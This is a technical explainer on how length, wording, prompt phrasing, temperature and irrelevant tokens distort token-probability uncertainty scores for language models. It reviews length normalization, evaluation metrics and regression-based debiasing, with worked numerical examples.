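# How length, phrasing and irrelevant tokens distort token-probability uncertainty scores

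## How token probabilities become an uncertainty score, and what distorts it

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into an *uncertainty score*, a number that should be higher the more likely the answer is to be wrong.

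Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, group uncertainty scores by what they are based on, which can be token probabilities, agreement among several sampled answers, the model's internal activations, or the model's reply when asked whether an answer is right. Token probabilities are appealing because the simplest scores based on them need only one answer, no training, and an interface that returns the probabilities along with the text.

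Uncertainty scores are mainly used for *selective answering*, in which a system shows the answers with low uncertainty and withholds the rest or passes them to a person. This works only to the extent that the score tracks correctness, but token probabilities also depend on many other things. Two answers can make the same claim and get different scores because one is longer, opens with a different word, or follows a differently phrased prompt. A property that shifts the score for reasons other than the answer's chance of being correct is called a *confound*.

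### From token probabilities to scores

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. At position $l$ the model takes in the prompt and the tokens so far, $y_{<l}$, and produces a raw number, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole answer:

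$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

This is an identity. It does not assume that the tokens are independent, since each factor already takes account of everything before it. (The last factor is usually the probability of a marker that ends the answer.)

Products of many small numbers are awkward, so the literature works with logarithms, here natural ones throughout. The *token surprisal* is $s_l = -\ln P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$: zero for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 for 0.01. Adding up the token surprisals gives the *sequence surprisal*:

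$$S(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} s_l = -\ln P(y \mid x)$$

Some papers call the matching score "maximum sequence probability", or MSP. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) gives it as $1 - P(y \mid x)$, which ranks answers in the same order as $S$.

Dividing the surprisal by the number of tokens $L$ gives the *length-normalized surprisal*, $S(y \mid x)/L$. Its exponential is the *perplexity*, and the reciprocal of the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. All three again rank outputs by uncertainty in the same order.

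*Token entropy* uses the whole next-token distribution, including all the tokens that the model did not write:

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x) \ln P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

*Mean token entropy* is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions of an answer. Suppose that at some position a model gives three city names the probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The entropy there is 1.01 whichever name the model writes, but the surprisal is 0.80 if it writes the first and 1.90 if it writes the third. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, relate entropy to the chance of an error at that position, and the surprisal of the chosen token to the chance that this particular token is the error.

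All of these scores attach to one answer. *Predictive entropy* attaches to the question. It is the average sequence surprisal over the answers that the model might give:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x) \ln P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(Y \mid x)\big]$$

Computing this sum exactly is infeasible, because a vocabulary of $K$ tokens allows $K^L$ possible answers of length $L$, and each would need its own pass through the model. The usual estimate samples $N$ answers and averages their sequence surprisals. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, warn that this average is hard to estimate from a finite sample, because improbable answers with very large surprisals dominate it. A second estimate adds up the token entropies along each sampled answer and averages those sums. By the chain rule for entropy, both methods estimate the same quantity. Malinin and Gales expect the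 second to vary less when there are few samples, and the first to be more sensitive to which answers are sampled.

Papers do not all use the same formula for "entropy". Malinin and Gales divide each sampled answer's surprisal by its length before averaging, as do Kang and colleagues in their survey. Vashurin and colleagues define entropy without this division and list the length-divided form as a variant.

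### Ranking and calibration

To test an uncertainty score, a researcher collects a model's responses to questions with known answers and labels each response right or wrong using a *correctness function*, which can be a rule or a model. The researcher can then evaluate two separate properties of the score.

One is whether it puts the answers in the right order. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

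$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(U_{\text{correct}} < U_{\text{incorrect}}\big)$$

with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs a yes-or-no label. Where quality comes in degrees, as in translation, the tester must first choose a cutoff, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that the choice has been quite arbitrary, so that results from different papers do not compare.

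The *prediction-rejection ratio*, or PRR, avoids the cutoff. The tester discards answers one after another, the most uncertain first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. A good score makes that curve climb quickly. PRR compares the area under the curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

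Random discarding gets 0 and the oracle gets 1. A score that throws out the good answers first falls below 0.

Uncertainty scores can also be judged by their calibration. A confidence value $c$ is *calibrated* if, among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct: $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p$. Calibration does not guarantee that a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counterexample: a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns confidence 0.70 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Conversely, a score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly without being calibrated. A sequence surprisal of 1.41, for example, is not a probability, and converting it to $e^{-1.41} \approx 0.24$ does not give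 the probability that the answer is right.

Selective answering depends on how answers rank by uncertainty. The system answers when the uncertainty is below a threshold. Squaring or doubling every surprisal would move the threshold but not change which answers fall below it. An operator who wants a particular error rate needs labelled examples to choose the threshold. But if the operator fixes how many questions the system should answer, the ranking alone determines which ones.

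This is also why a confound does lasting damage. If length added the same amount to every answer's score, nobody would need to care. It adds different amounts to different answers, and so reorders them. Recalibration does not undo that. The isotonic method that Vashurin and colleagues propose fits a monotonic curve, one that never changes direction, from uncertainty scores to expected quality on a held-out set, and it deliberately preserves the order. Any method that sees only the score must give two answers with equal scores the same confidence, even if one is true and the other false. (Kang and colleagues use "calibration" more loosely, for mapping scores of different ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1.)

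### One string and one claim

The chain rule gives the probability of a particular sequence of tokens, but the user wants to know whether the claim is true. A person who says a vaccine is likely to work, for example, is expressing confidence in the vaccine rather than in the wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) described this mismatch early, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They wrote that a model's log-probabilities represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, and that a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them.

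A better quantity, one step closer to what the user wants, is the probability that the model expresses a given meaning in any form at all. If $c$ is the set of strings that share the meaning, then in the notation of Kuhn and colleagues

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

Which strings belong in the set depends on the question. The word "Paris" asserts nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. One might list the main variants of a short factual answer, but the paraphrases of a complex claim are too many to list and have no clear boundary, as Lin, Hilton and Evans note, so in practice one has to estimate the sum from samples.

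Multiple-choice tests have a smaller version of the same problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described how "computer" and "PC" compete for a finite amount of probability even though they name the same concept. If "computer" is the right answer and "PC" is not listed, any probability the model gives to "PC" is not counted toward the right answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this cannot change the predicted option as long as the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if three options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, then 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to the runner-up's synonyms, the runner-up would reach only 0.40. If there were two options at 0.40 and 0.25, with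 0.35 elsewhere, the order could flip. Even when the predicted option cannot change, the uncertainty score can still be distorted. In the first example, a score computed from the winner's 0.50 is off if part of the remaining 0.10 belongs to the winner's own synonyms.

String probability also reflects how common the message is. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate how likely someone is to express a message from how they word it. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", because people talk about some man or other far more often than about a Cordelia. The two sentences are equally grammatical, and nothing suggests that either is more likely to be true. An answer that contains a rare name can likewise get a lower probability because the name is rare. Their framework assumes exactly one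 grammatical string per message, so it counts two wordings of one fact as two messages and does not deal with paraphrase.

Even the sum over all wordings measures only how likely the model is to make a claim, not whether the claim is true, and a model can put most of its probability on a popular mistake. A model can also give each correct answer a low probability when a question has many of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested a model on prompts like "Name any prime number below 208". A model that knew all 46 such primes and chose evenly among them would give each a probability of about 0.02 and a surprisal of 3.83, with no chance of being wrong. Grouping paraphrases would not help, since 7 and 11 are different answers.

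### Paris and Sydney

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that each word is one token and that the model is certain to stop after the last word. A model asked for the capital of France gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.60. It could also answer "The capital of France is Paris", with token probabilities 0.30, 0.90, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. When asked for the capital of Australia, it wrongly answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (the capital is Canberra), with token probabilities 0.60, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.45.

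| Answer | String probability | Sequence surprisal | Length-normalized surprisal | Geometric mean | Probability of the city's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (true) | 0.600 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" (true) | 0.244 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (false) | 0.244 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The two true answers make the same claim, so a score of the claim's reliability should treat them alike. The short form has a much lower sequence surprisal, 0.51 against 1.41, and so appears safer, but dividing by length reverses the order, with 0.51 for the short form and 0.24 for the long one. Adding the probabilities of the two strings, as the formula for a meaning requires, gives the claim that the capital is Paris a probability of at least 0.844. That is a surprisal of at most 0.17, lower than either form gets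 under either score.

*Length* affects the score because token surprisal is never negative, so each further token either raises the sum or leaves it unchanged. At a steady 0.98 per token, an answer of 6 tokens has a probability of 0.89 and one of 60 tokens has 0.30. Some of the increase in summed surprisal can be legitimate, because a longer answer may make more claims and so have more ways to go wrong, but the long Paris sentence makes no additional claim. Length normalization is the oldest remedy and has been tested extensively in translation and speech recognition, but it can overcorrect. In the Paris sentence, the words "of France is" mostly repeat the question, so they are nearly certain and lower the average surprisal. Padding has the same effect on a false answer. Six more tokens at 0.99 would lower the Sydney sentence's average surprisal from 0.24 to 0.12, even though the answer would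 still be false.

*Wording* affects the score at the first token, where the model divides its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The". This split lowers the probability of each form. The word "The" has a surprisal of 1.20, about 85% of the long sentence's total, which reflects uncertainty about how to begin. One way to address this is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

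The second and third sentences get the same scores because of *irrelevant tokens*. Their lengths are equal, and so are their products, because 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.95 and 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.45 both come to 0.2565 and the other factors match. So neither score distinguishes the true sentence from the false one, although the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" only 0.45. The city name accounts for under 4% of the surprisal in the true sentence and 57% in the false one, but the sum gives surprisal on the article the same weight as surprisal on the answer. Relevance weights are meant to change this by multiplying each token's surprisal by a number for its importance to the meaning.

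The three answers give two pairs to rank, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Sequence surprisal orders one pair correctly and ties the other, for an AUROC of 0.75. Length-normalized surprisal ranks the false Sydney sentence above the plain correct "Paris" and ties the other pair, for an AUROC of 0.25. The surprisal of the city's name alone orders both pairs correctly. These numbers are invented, and others would favor different scores, so the example isn't evidence about which score works best on real answers. It does show that a score can rank answers wrongly even when every token probability is read off correctly.

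### The prompt and the temperature

Two more distortions come from outside the answer. Every factor in the chain rule depends on $x$, so an answer's probability changes with the *scoring context*, the text placed before the answer when its token probabilities are read. Kang and colleagues point out that a prompt for a single task can be phrased in many ways, and that the model's responses vary with the phrasing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the France question now ends with "Reply in a full sentence", and that this raises the probability of "The" from 0.30 to 0.90 and changes nothing else. The sentence's probability triples to 0.73 and its surprisal drops from 1.41 to 0.31, although the model has no new information about France.

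*Sampling temperature* is the number $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax. Dividing by $T$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} P(u)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the first token of the France answer is "Paris" with probability 0.60, "The" with 0.30 and "It" with 0.10 at $T = 1$. These probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. "Paris" stays the most probable, but the difference in surprisal between "Paris" and "The" changes from 0.69 at $T = 1$ to 1.39 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.35 at $T = 2$. Lowering the temperature therefore increases the penalty on the less likely wording, and raising it reduces the penalty.

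Temperature can affect an uncertainty score in two ways. It changes the probabilities used in the score if the software records them after dividing the logits by the temperature. It also changes which answers are sampled, and therefore any average over samples, such as predictive entropy. Recording the probabilities before the division prevents only the first effect.

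## Dividing by length: translation and speech recognition

Machine translation researchers knew about the length distortion well before large language models existed. A neural translation system produces a sentence token by token, using the same chain rule as a language model, and searches for the sentence with the highest probability. There are far too many candidates to check, so it uses *beam search*, which extends the $k$ most probable partial translations at each step and drops the rest. Although a wider beam (a larger $k$) searches more thoroughly, it often gave worse translations. The systems also tended to produce translations that were too short. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the two problems had the same cause.

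Their Russian–English system scored 24.9 BLEU (a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a human translation) with a beam of 10, 22.5 with a beam of 150, and 3.7 with a beam of 1,000. Over the same range, its output shrank from 90% of the correct length to 31%. At the widest beam, 37.3% of the translations were empty.

One of their examples shows how an empty translation can outscore the correct one. For a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, stopping at once has a log-probability of −10.1, which ranks only 622nd among the options for the first step. The correct translation's log-probability falls with every token and is below −10.1 by the third. A beam of 10 drops the empty translation at the first step, but a beam of 1,000 keeps it, and it ends up with the highest score because every longer translation falls below it.

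Murray and Chiang trace this to *label bias*. The probabilities of all the ways to continue a partial sentence must add up to 1, so if the model overestimates the probability of the beginning, later steps cannot lower the total probability of the sentences that start that way. After the stop token, the only continuation is the empty one, which has probability 1. The model therefore has to get the probability of the whole sentence right when it assigns a probability to stopping.

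Three corrections were in common use. In terms of sequence surprisal $S$ and length $L$, they are:

- Length normalization: $S/L$.
- Google's correction: $S \cdot \left(\frac{6}{5+L}\right)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\alpha = 0$ leaves $S$ as it was.
- A word reward: $S - \gamma L$, which takes a fixed amount $\gamma$ off the surprisal for each token.

Murray and Chiang compared length normalization with the word reward. With a beam of 10, the Russian–English system scored 26.2 BLEU with normalization and 26.5 with the reward. With a beam of 1,000, it scored 25.3 and 25.7. Normalization needs no tuning, which is probably part of its appeal, whereas the best value of the reward, $\gamma$, ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 depending on the languages and the beam width.

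### Why the sum grows

When beam search compares candidate translations of a sentence, the bias against longer sequences makes the output too short. The same bias makes long answers look unreliable when uncertainty scores are used to compare answers to different questions.

Suppose that a model predicts every token equally well, in the sense that each token has the same expected surprisal $h$ wherever it stands. Expectations add, whether or not the tokens are independent, so for an answer of $L$ tokens

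$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}[s_l] = hL$$

The expected surprisal $hL$ grows linearly with length $L$, and an answer with exactly that surprisal has probability $e^{-hL}$, which shrinks exponentially. A better model would lower $h$, but not to zero, because language usually leaves some choice about the next word.

With $h = 0.05$, which corresponds to a token probability of about 0.95, the expected surprisal is 0.5 for a 10-token answer and 5.0 for a 100-token answer. The 90 extra tokens add 4.5, even though each is well predicted. A single token with a probability of 0.05 adds only 3.0, even if it states the fact that the user asked for.

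Dividing by $L$ gives an expected value of $h$ at every length. Malinin and Gales made this argument for uncertainty scores, which earlier researchers had not consistently normalized by length. They noted that distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so they replaced every uncertainty measure with its "rate", the information-theory term for entropy per symbol.

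### The test on translation and speech

In an appendix, they also tested the effect of dividing by length. They trained ten English-to-German translation models on data from the 2017 WMT competition and six speech recognition models on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The models for each task form an ensemble, which means they are copies of the same model that start from different random parameters. At each step, the ensemble averages its members' next-token probabilities.

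In the error-detection test, they replaced the ensemble's outputs with the correct text, starting with the most uncertain, and summarized the improvement with the prediction-rejection ratio. In the *out-of-distribution* test, they tested whether the score could separate ordinary test inputs from unusual ones, such as speech from business meetings or sentences with their words shuffled. AUROC here is the probability that an ordinary input gets lower uncertainty than an unusual one. The table gives results for the surprisal-based score, which is the surprisal of the best output in the error-detection test and a weighted average over the outputs in the beam in the out-of-distribution test.

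| Test | Measure | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, clean audiobook speech | PRR | 0.563 | 0.685 |
| Errors, harder audiobook speech | PRR | 0.544 | 0.760 |
| Errors, meeting speech | PRR | 0.266 | 0.668 |
| Errors, English–German translation | PRR | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| Unusual input, meeting speech | AUROC | 0.898 | 0.979 |
| Unusual input, French speech | AUROC | 0.994 | 0.997 |
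| Unusual input, transcripts of spoken English to translate | AUROC | 0.555 | 0.741 |
| Unusual input, shuffled English to translate | AUROC | 0.687 | 0.827 |
| Unusual input, French text to translate | AUROC | 0.509 | 0.217 |
| Unusual input, German text to translate | AUROC | 0.371 | 0.349 |

Dividing by length helps in every row except the last two, and it helps a great deal in error detection. On meeting speech, undivided surprisal predicted errors poorly. Three other undivided scores, which measure how much the ensemble's members disagree, fell to −0.012 there, slightly worse than random.

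Some of this gain comes from how Malinin and Gales measured quality. Speech recognition researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One mistake gives a rate of 100% in a one-word utterance and 5% in a twenty-word one. A score that divides by length suits a quality measure that does the same. The undivided score may have done so badly on meetings because they are full of utterances like "yeah" and "okay". A misheard "yeah" has a 100% error rate but only one word's worth of surprisal. BLEU also depends on the proportion of matching words. The result therefore doesn't show whether to divide by length when an answer is simply right or wrong, since one bad token in fifty can make the whole answer false.

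### When the model copies its input

French text is an exception to this pattern because the English–German ensemble tends to copy French words into its output and assign them high probabilities. Its uncertainty is therefore usually lower on French, which it cannot translate, than on English. The length-normalized score has an AUROC of 0.217, so anyone who relied on it would mostly pick out the wrong inputs.

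Leaving out the division raises the figure to 0.509. The figure for token entropy rises from 0.271 to 0.637, and that for the best disagreement measure from 0.796 to 0.877. Malinin and Gales suggest that long sentences are responsible, because a longer sentence is more likely to contain at least one token that fails to copy, and the ensemble members disagree sharply at that token. Averaging dilutes this spike across all the tokens that copied without trouble, whereas summing preserves it.

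These are large improvements, but 0.509 is still about chance, so leaving out the division only turns the surprisal score from misleading to useless. The comparison also cannot rule out that the undivided score is detecting length rather than failed copies. A vocabulary built for English and German probably splits French words into more pieces, so the copied outputs would contain more tokens, which would raise any undivided score.

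German input is also an exception in Malinin and Gales's figures, though a milder one than French, which they describe as the only exception. The surprisal and token entropy scores both do slightly better on German without dividing by length, but the disagreement measures do better with it.

### What the division costs

The geometric mean that corresponds to length-normalized surprisal, $P(y \mid x)^{1/L}$, is not a probability, because its values for all possible answers do not add up to 1. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a geometric mean of 0.60 and "The capital of France is Paris" had 0.79, so these two answers alone add up to 1.39. A model that chooses evenly among 1,000 tokens at each of two steps has a million possible answers, each with a geometric mean of 0.001, and these add up to 1,000. We therefore cannot get the probability of a claim by adding the geometric means of several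 wordings, as we can by adding their probabilities.

Averaging also hides a single bad token. An answer might contain one token with a probability of 0.05, perhaps a date that the model is guessing, while every other token has a probability of 0.99. The doubtful token has a surprisal of 3.00, and the others have about 0.01 each. The comparison here is with answers in which every token has a probability of 0.90.

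| Answer | Sequence surprisal | Length-normalized surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, one at 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.61 |
| 50 tokens, one at 0.05 | 3.49 | 0.07 |
| 5 tokens, all at 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.105 |
| 50 tokens, all at 0.90 | 5.27 | 0.105 |

In a five-token answer, the guess stands out, with an average of 0.61. In a fifty-token answer, the average falls to 0.07, lower than the 0.105 of a short answer with no bad token. From 32 tokens on, a system that ranks by the average will treat the answer with the guess as safer than the short one. Ranking by the sum can also mislead, because the sum is lower for the fifty-token answer with the guess (3.49) than for a fifty-token answer with only mild uncertainty throughout (5.27).

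### Overcorrection against short outputs

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, saw both problems in a *cascade*, where a small model answers every question first and a rule based on its uncertainty determines which questions go to a larger model that needs more compute. They used two sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google, and compared the sum of the token log-probabilities with the average.

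On French–English translation, using the sum sent the long outputs to the larger model, while using the average sent the short ones. To see what a good rule would do, Gupta and colleagues built an oracle that sends the sentences where the larger model improves the translation most. It also favored long outputs, but less strongly than the sum did. Length was informative here because the small model's longest outputs tended to repeat a phrase over and over, which a larger model can fix. Dividing by length removed this information along with the bias.

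They scored each rule by the area under a curve that plots the quality of the cascade's answers against the share of questions passed on. On French–English translation, the sum beat random choice by 2.8%, while the average did 1.0% worse than random. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the sum was 13.1% worse than random and the average 3.6% better. Across all 17 datasets, the sum did better on nine and the average on four, with four ties, and many of the differences were tiny. This only partly tests error detection, since passing on a question that both models get wrong doesn't improve the cascade's answers. Still, the results give little support to a general rule of dividing by length.

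Why would an average overcorrect? The derivation above assumed that tokens are equally predictable at every position, and they are not. Gupta and colleagues measured the small model's token probabilities in translation and found that they rise with position, so the model is least certain at the start. A simple way to represent this is to give each answer a fixed starting cost $a$ on top of the steady cost per token:

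$$S = a + hL \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{S}{L} = h + \frac{a}{L}$$

The sum still rises with length, but the average now falls. With $a = 1$ and $h = 0.05$, a 5-token answer has a sum of 1.25 and an average of 0.25, while a 50-token answer has a sum of 3.50 and an average of 0.07. Subtracting $hL$ from the sum gives both answers the same score. The word reward used in translation has this form, and later researchers estimate the remaining length trend by regression.

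Chance also affects the averages of short answers more than those of long ones. If token surprisals vary independently, an average over 4 tokens has five times the standard deviation of an average over 100. Short answers will then supply most of the extreme averages, both high and low, even if the model is no less certain about them.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the sum and the average with a quantile of the token probabilities. The lowest quantile is the probability of the least likely token, which an average hides. It caught repetitions and unknown characters in translations, and on French–English it matched the sum. On TriviaQA it did as badly as the sum, 13.1% below random. A higher quantile, which mostly passed on short outputs in translation, was the best of these simple rules on the language-inference dataset MNLI, at 7.3% above random. No single quantile worked well on every dataset,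 so they trained a small network that takes many quantiles, the sum and the average as inputs. It reached 15.5% above random on TriviaQA and did well on most of the other datasets. Unlike the simple scores, the network needs a labelled training set.

### Raw for short answers, normalized for long ones

More recently, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, recommended raw sequence probabilities for tasks with short answers and length-normalized ones for tasks with long answers. Their method is for multimodal models, which take in images, audio or video as well as text. It samples several answers to a question and adds two terms. One measures how widely the answers spread out in the model's internal representation of meaning, and the other is the average of $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of sampled answer $i$.

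With raw probabilities, that average estimates $1 - \sum_y P(y \mid x)^2$, the chance that two answers sampled for the same question will differ. It loses this meaning when geometric means replace the raw probabilities, because the model does not sample answers according to geometric means. Raw probabilities are therefore preferable where they work.

The raw version stops working for long answers. Lau and colleagues ran a reasoning model whose outputs averaged 1,740 tokens. An output of that length has a probability of about 0.00000003 at 0.99 per token, and far less at 0.98. In both cases $1 - p_i$ is practically 1, so it no longer distinguishes the answers. The problem comes from the formula $1 - p_i$ rather than from sequence probability itself. The two sequence surprisals, 17.5 and 35.2, are easy to distinguish, so someone who ranks answers by surprisal needs a different reason to normalize.

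The tests on short answers found little difference. Lau and colleagues ran both versions of their score on five sets of questions about images:

| Dataset | AUROC, raw probability | AUROC, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| AdVQA | 0.787 | 0.779 |
| OKVQA | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| MathVista | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.802 | 0.792 |

The largest gap is 0.010, and the direction varies. The gaps may be small partly because both versions share the same term for spread in meaning, which can hide differences in the other term. But scores computed from a single answer, which lack that term, are just as close. Sequence probability and perplexity gave AUROCs of 0.595 and 0.592 on AdVQA, 0.581 each on OKVQA, 0.628 and 0.616 on MathVista, and 0.540 and 0.537 on VQA-RAD. Dividing by length has little effect when answers are only a few tokens long, and for a one-token answer the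 two scores are identical. The raw version therefore loses no accuracy on short answers and keeps its meaning as a probability. This is a fair argument for using it, but not evidence that it ranks answers better.

The evidence is weaker for long answers. On two sets of reasoning problems, the normalized version reached AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.740, against 0.724 and 0.725 for the best competing method. Lau and colleagues did not include a raw version in that comparison, so it shows that the normalized score works on long outputs but not that normalizing improved it. On some reasoning tasks, normalization hurts. Lau and colleagues also mention that extracting the final answer from the long output and scoring only those tokens avoids most of the problem.

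## Removing the remaining length trend by regression

If every answer has a fixed amount of surprisal at the start plus a steady amount per token, the sum of its token surprisals rises with length and their average falls. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found both trends in real outputs and proposed removing them by regression.

They took 2,000 random items from each of their datasets and fitted one straight line to the uncertainty score and another to output quality, both as functions of output length. The datasets cover translation into English, XSum (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with German as the source language for translation. The quality measures are COMET for translation, AlignScore for XSum and accuracy for GSM8K. COMET is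 a trained model that rates translations, and AlignScore is a trained model that rates how well a summary agrees with its article.

| Dataset | Sequence surprisal | Length-normalized surprisal | Mean token entropy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English (WMT14) | +0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| XSum | +0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | +0.062 |
| GSM8K | +0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |

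Lengths run from 0 to 1, and the scores are normalized too. A slope of +0.445 therefore means that sequence surprisal rises by a little under half of its scale between the shortest and the longest outputs. (The score that Vashurin and colleagues call perplexity is the length-normalized surprisal, without the exponential.)

On German–English, dividing by length shrinks the trend to about a sixth of its size and reverses its direction. On XSum, it replaces a mild upward trend with a downward one that is almost twice as steep. In all 24 combinations of three models and eight translation datasets, sequence surprisal rises with length, while length-normalized surprisal and mean token entropy fall. On Finnish–English, though, the fall in length-normalized surprisal is too small to distinguish from zero for two of the three models.

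The score probably falls because later tokens are easier to predict, as Gupta and colleagues found in translation. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning data, where average token log-probability rises steadily from the beginning of a response to the end.

### Subtracting the line

The correction works on scores that have already been computed, so it needs no change to the model. It has three steps:

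1. Collect outputs from the model on the task, and record each output's length $|y|$ and uncertainty score $u(y)$. This step needs no correctness labels.
2. Fit a line by least squares, $\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta$. This gives the score to expect at each length.
3. For a new output, subtract the expected score from the actual one:

$$u_{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

The result, called a *residual*, is positive if the output is more uncertain than usual for its length and negative if it is less uncertain.

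Suppose that four training outputs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens have sequence surprisals of 2.0, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.0. The least-squares line is $\hat{u} = 0.11\,|y| + 0.75$. These are three new outputs, again with invented numbers:

| Output | Sequence surprisal | Length-normalized surprisal | Expected surprisal | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 tokens | 1.7 | 0.17 | 1.85 | −0.15 |
| B, 12 tokens | 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.07 | +0.93 |
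| C, 40 tokens | 5.6 | 0.14 | 5.15 | +0.45 |

C ranks as the most uncertain output by sum and the least uncertain by average. The residual ranks it between A and B, because a sum of 5.6 is somewhat high for 40 tokens but 3.0 is very high for 12.

$\beta$ is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For sequence surprisal, the corrected score ranks outputs by $S - \alpha L$. This is the word reward from machine translation, except that $\alpha$ comes from the trend in the scores instead of from tuning. For length-normalized surprisal, $\alpha$ is usually negative, so the subtraction adds a small penalty for each token.

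The units of length and score don't affect this ranking. Rescaling length to run from 0 to 1 changes $\alpha$ but not the residuals, and doubling every score doubles every residual. A nonlinear change to either can alter the ranking. For example, length-normalized surprisal and its exponential rank outputs identically before the correction, but their residuals can rank them differently.

### When longer answers are worse

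Some of the relationship between length and uncertainty may be genuine. If long answers are wrong more often, a good uncertainty score should be higher for them on average. Subtracting the regression line makes the average trend zero, which removes any genuine effect along with the spurious one. This is correct only if quality doesn't change with length.

On GSM8K, fitted accuracy falls from the shortest solutions to the longest, by 0.277 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.190 for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that harder problems need longer chains of reasoning, which leave more room for errors. On XSum, quality rises slightly with length, by 0.062 for Llama and 0.126 for Gemma, perhaps because a longer summary can include more of what matters.

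For such tasks they fit a second line, this time to quality, $\hat{q}(y) = \delta |y| + \gamma$, and subtract its prediction as well:

$$u_{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$$

The minus sign is there because high quality should mean low uncertainty. Fitting $\hat{q}$ requires quality labels, but applying it to new outputs does not.

For example, two GSM8K solutions could have the same length-normalized surprisal, 0.30 on a 0-to-1 scale. The regression lines in this example are $\hat{u} = 0.35 - 0.11\,|y|$ and $\hat{q} = 0.80 - 0.28\,|y|$, with rounded slopes from Llama and invented intercepts.

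| | Short solution, length 0.2 | Long solution, length 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Expected score | 0.328 | 0.262 |
| Residual | −0.028 | +0.038 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.744 | 0.576 |
| Corrected score | −0.772 | −0.538 |

The long solution now ranks as more uncertain. Of the 0.234 gap, 0.168 comes from the difference in expected accuracy and the rest from the residuals.

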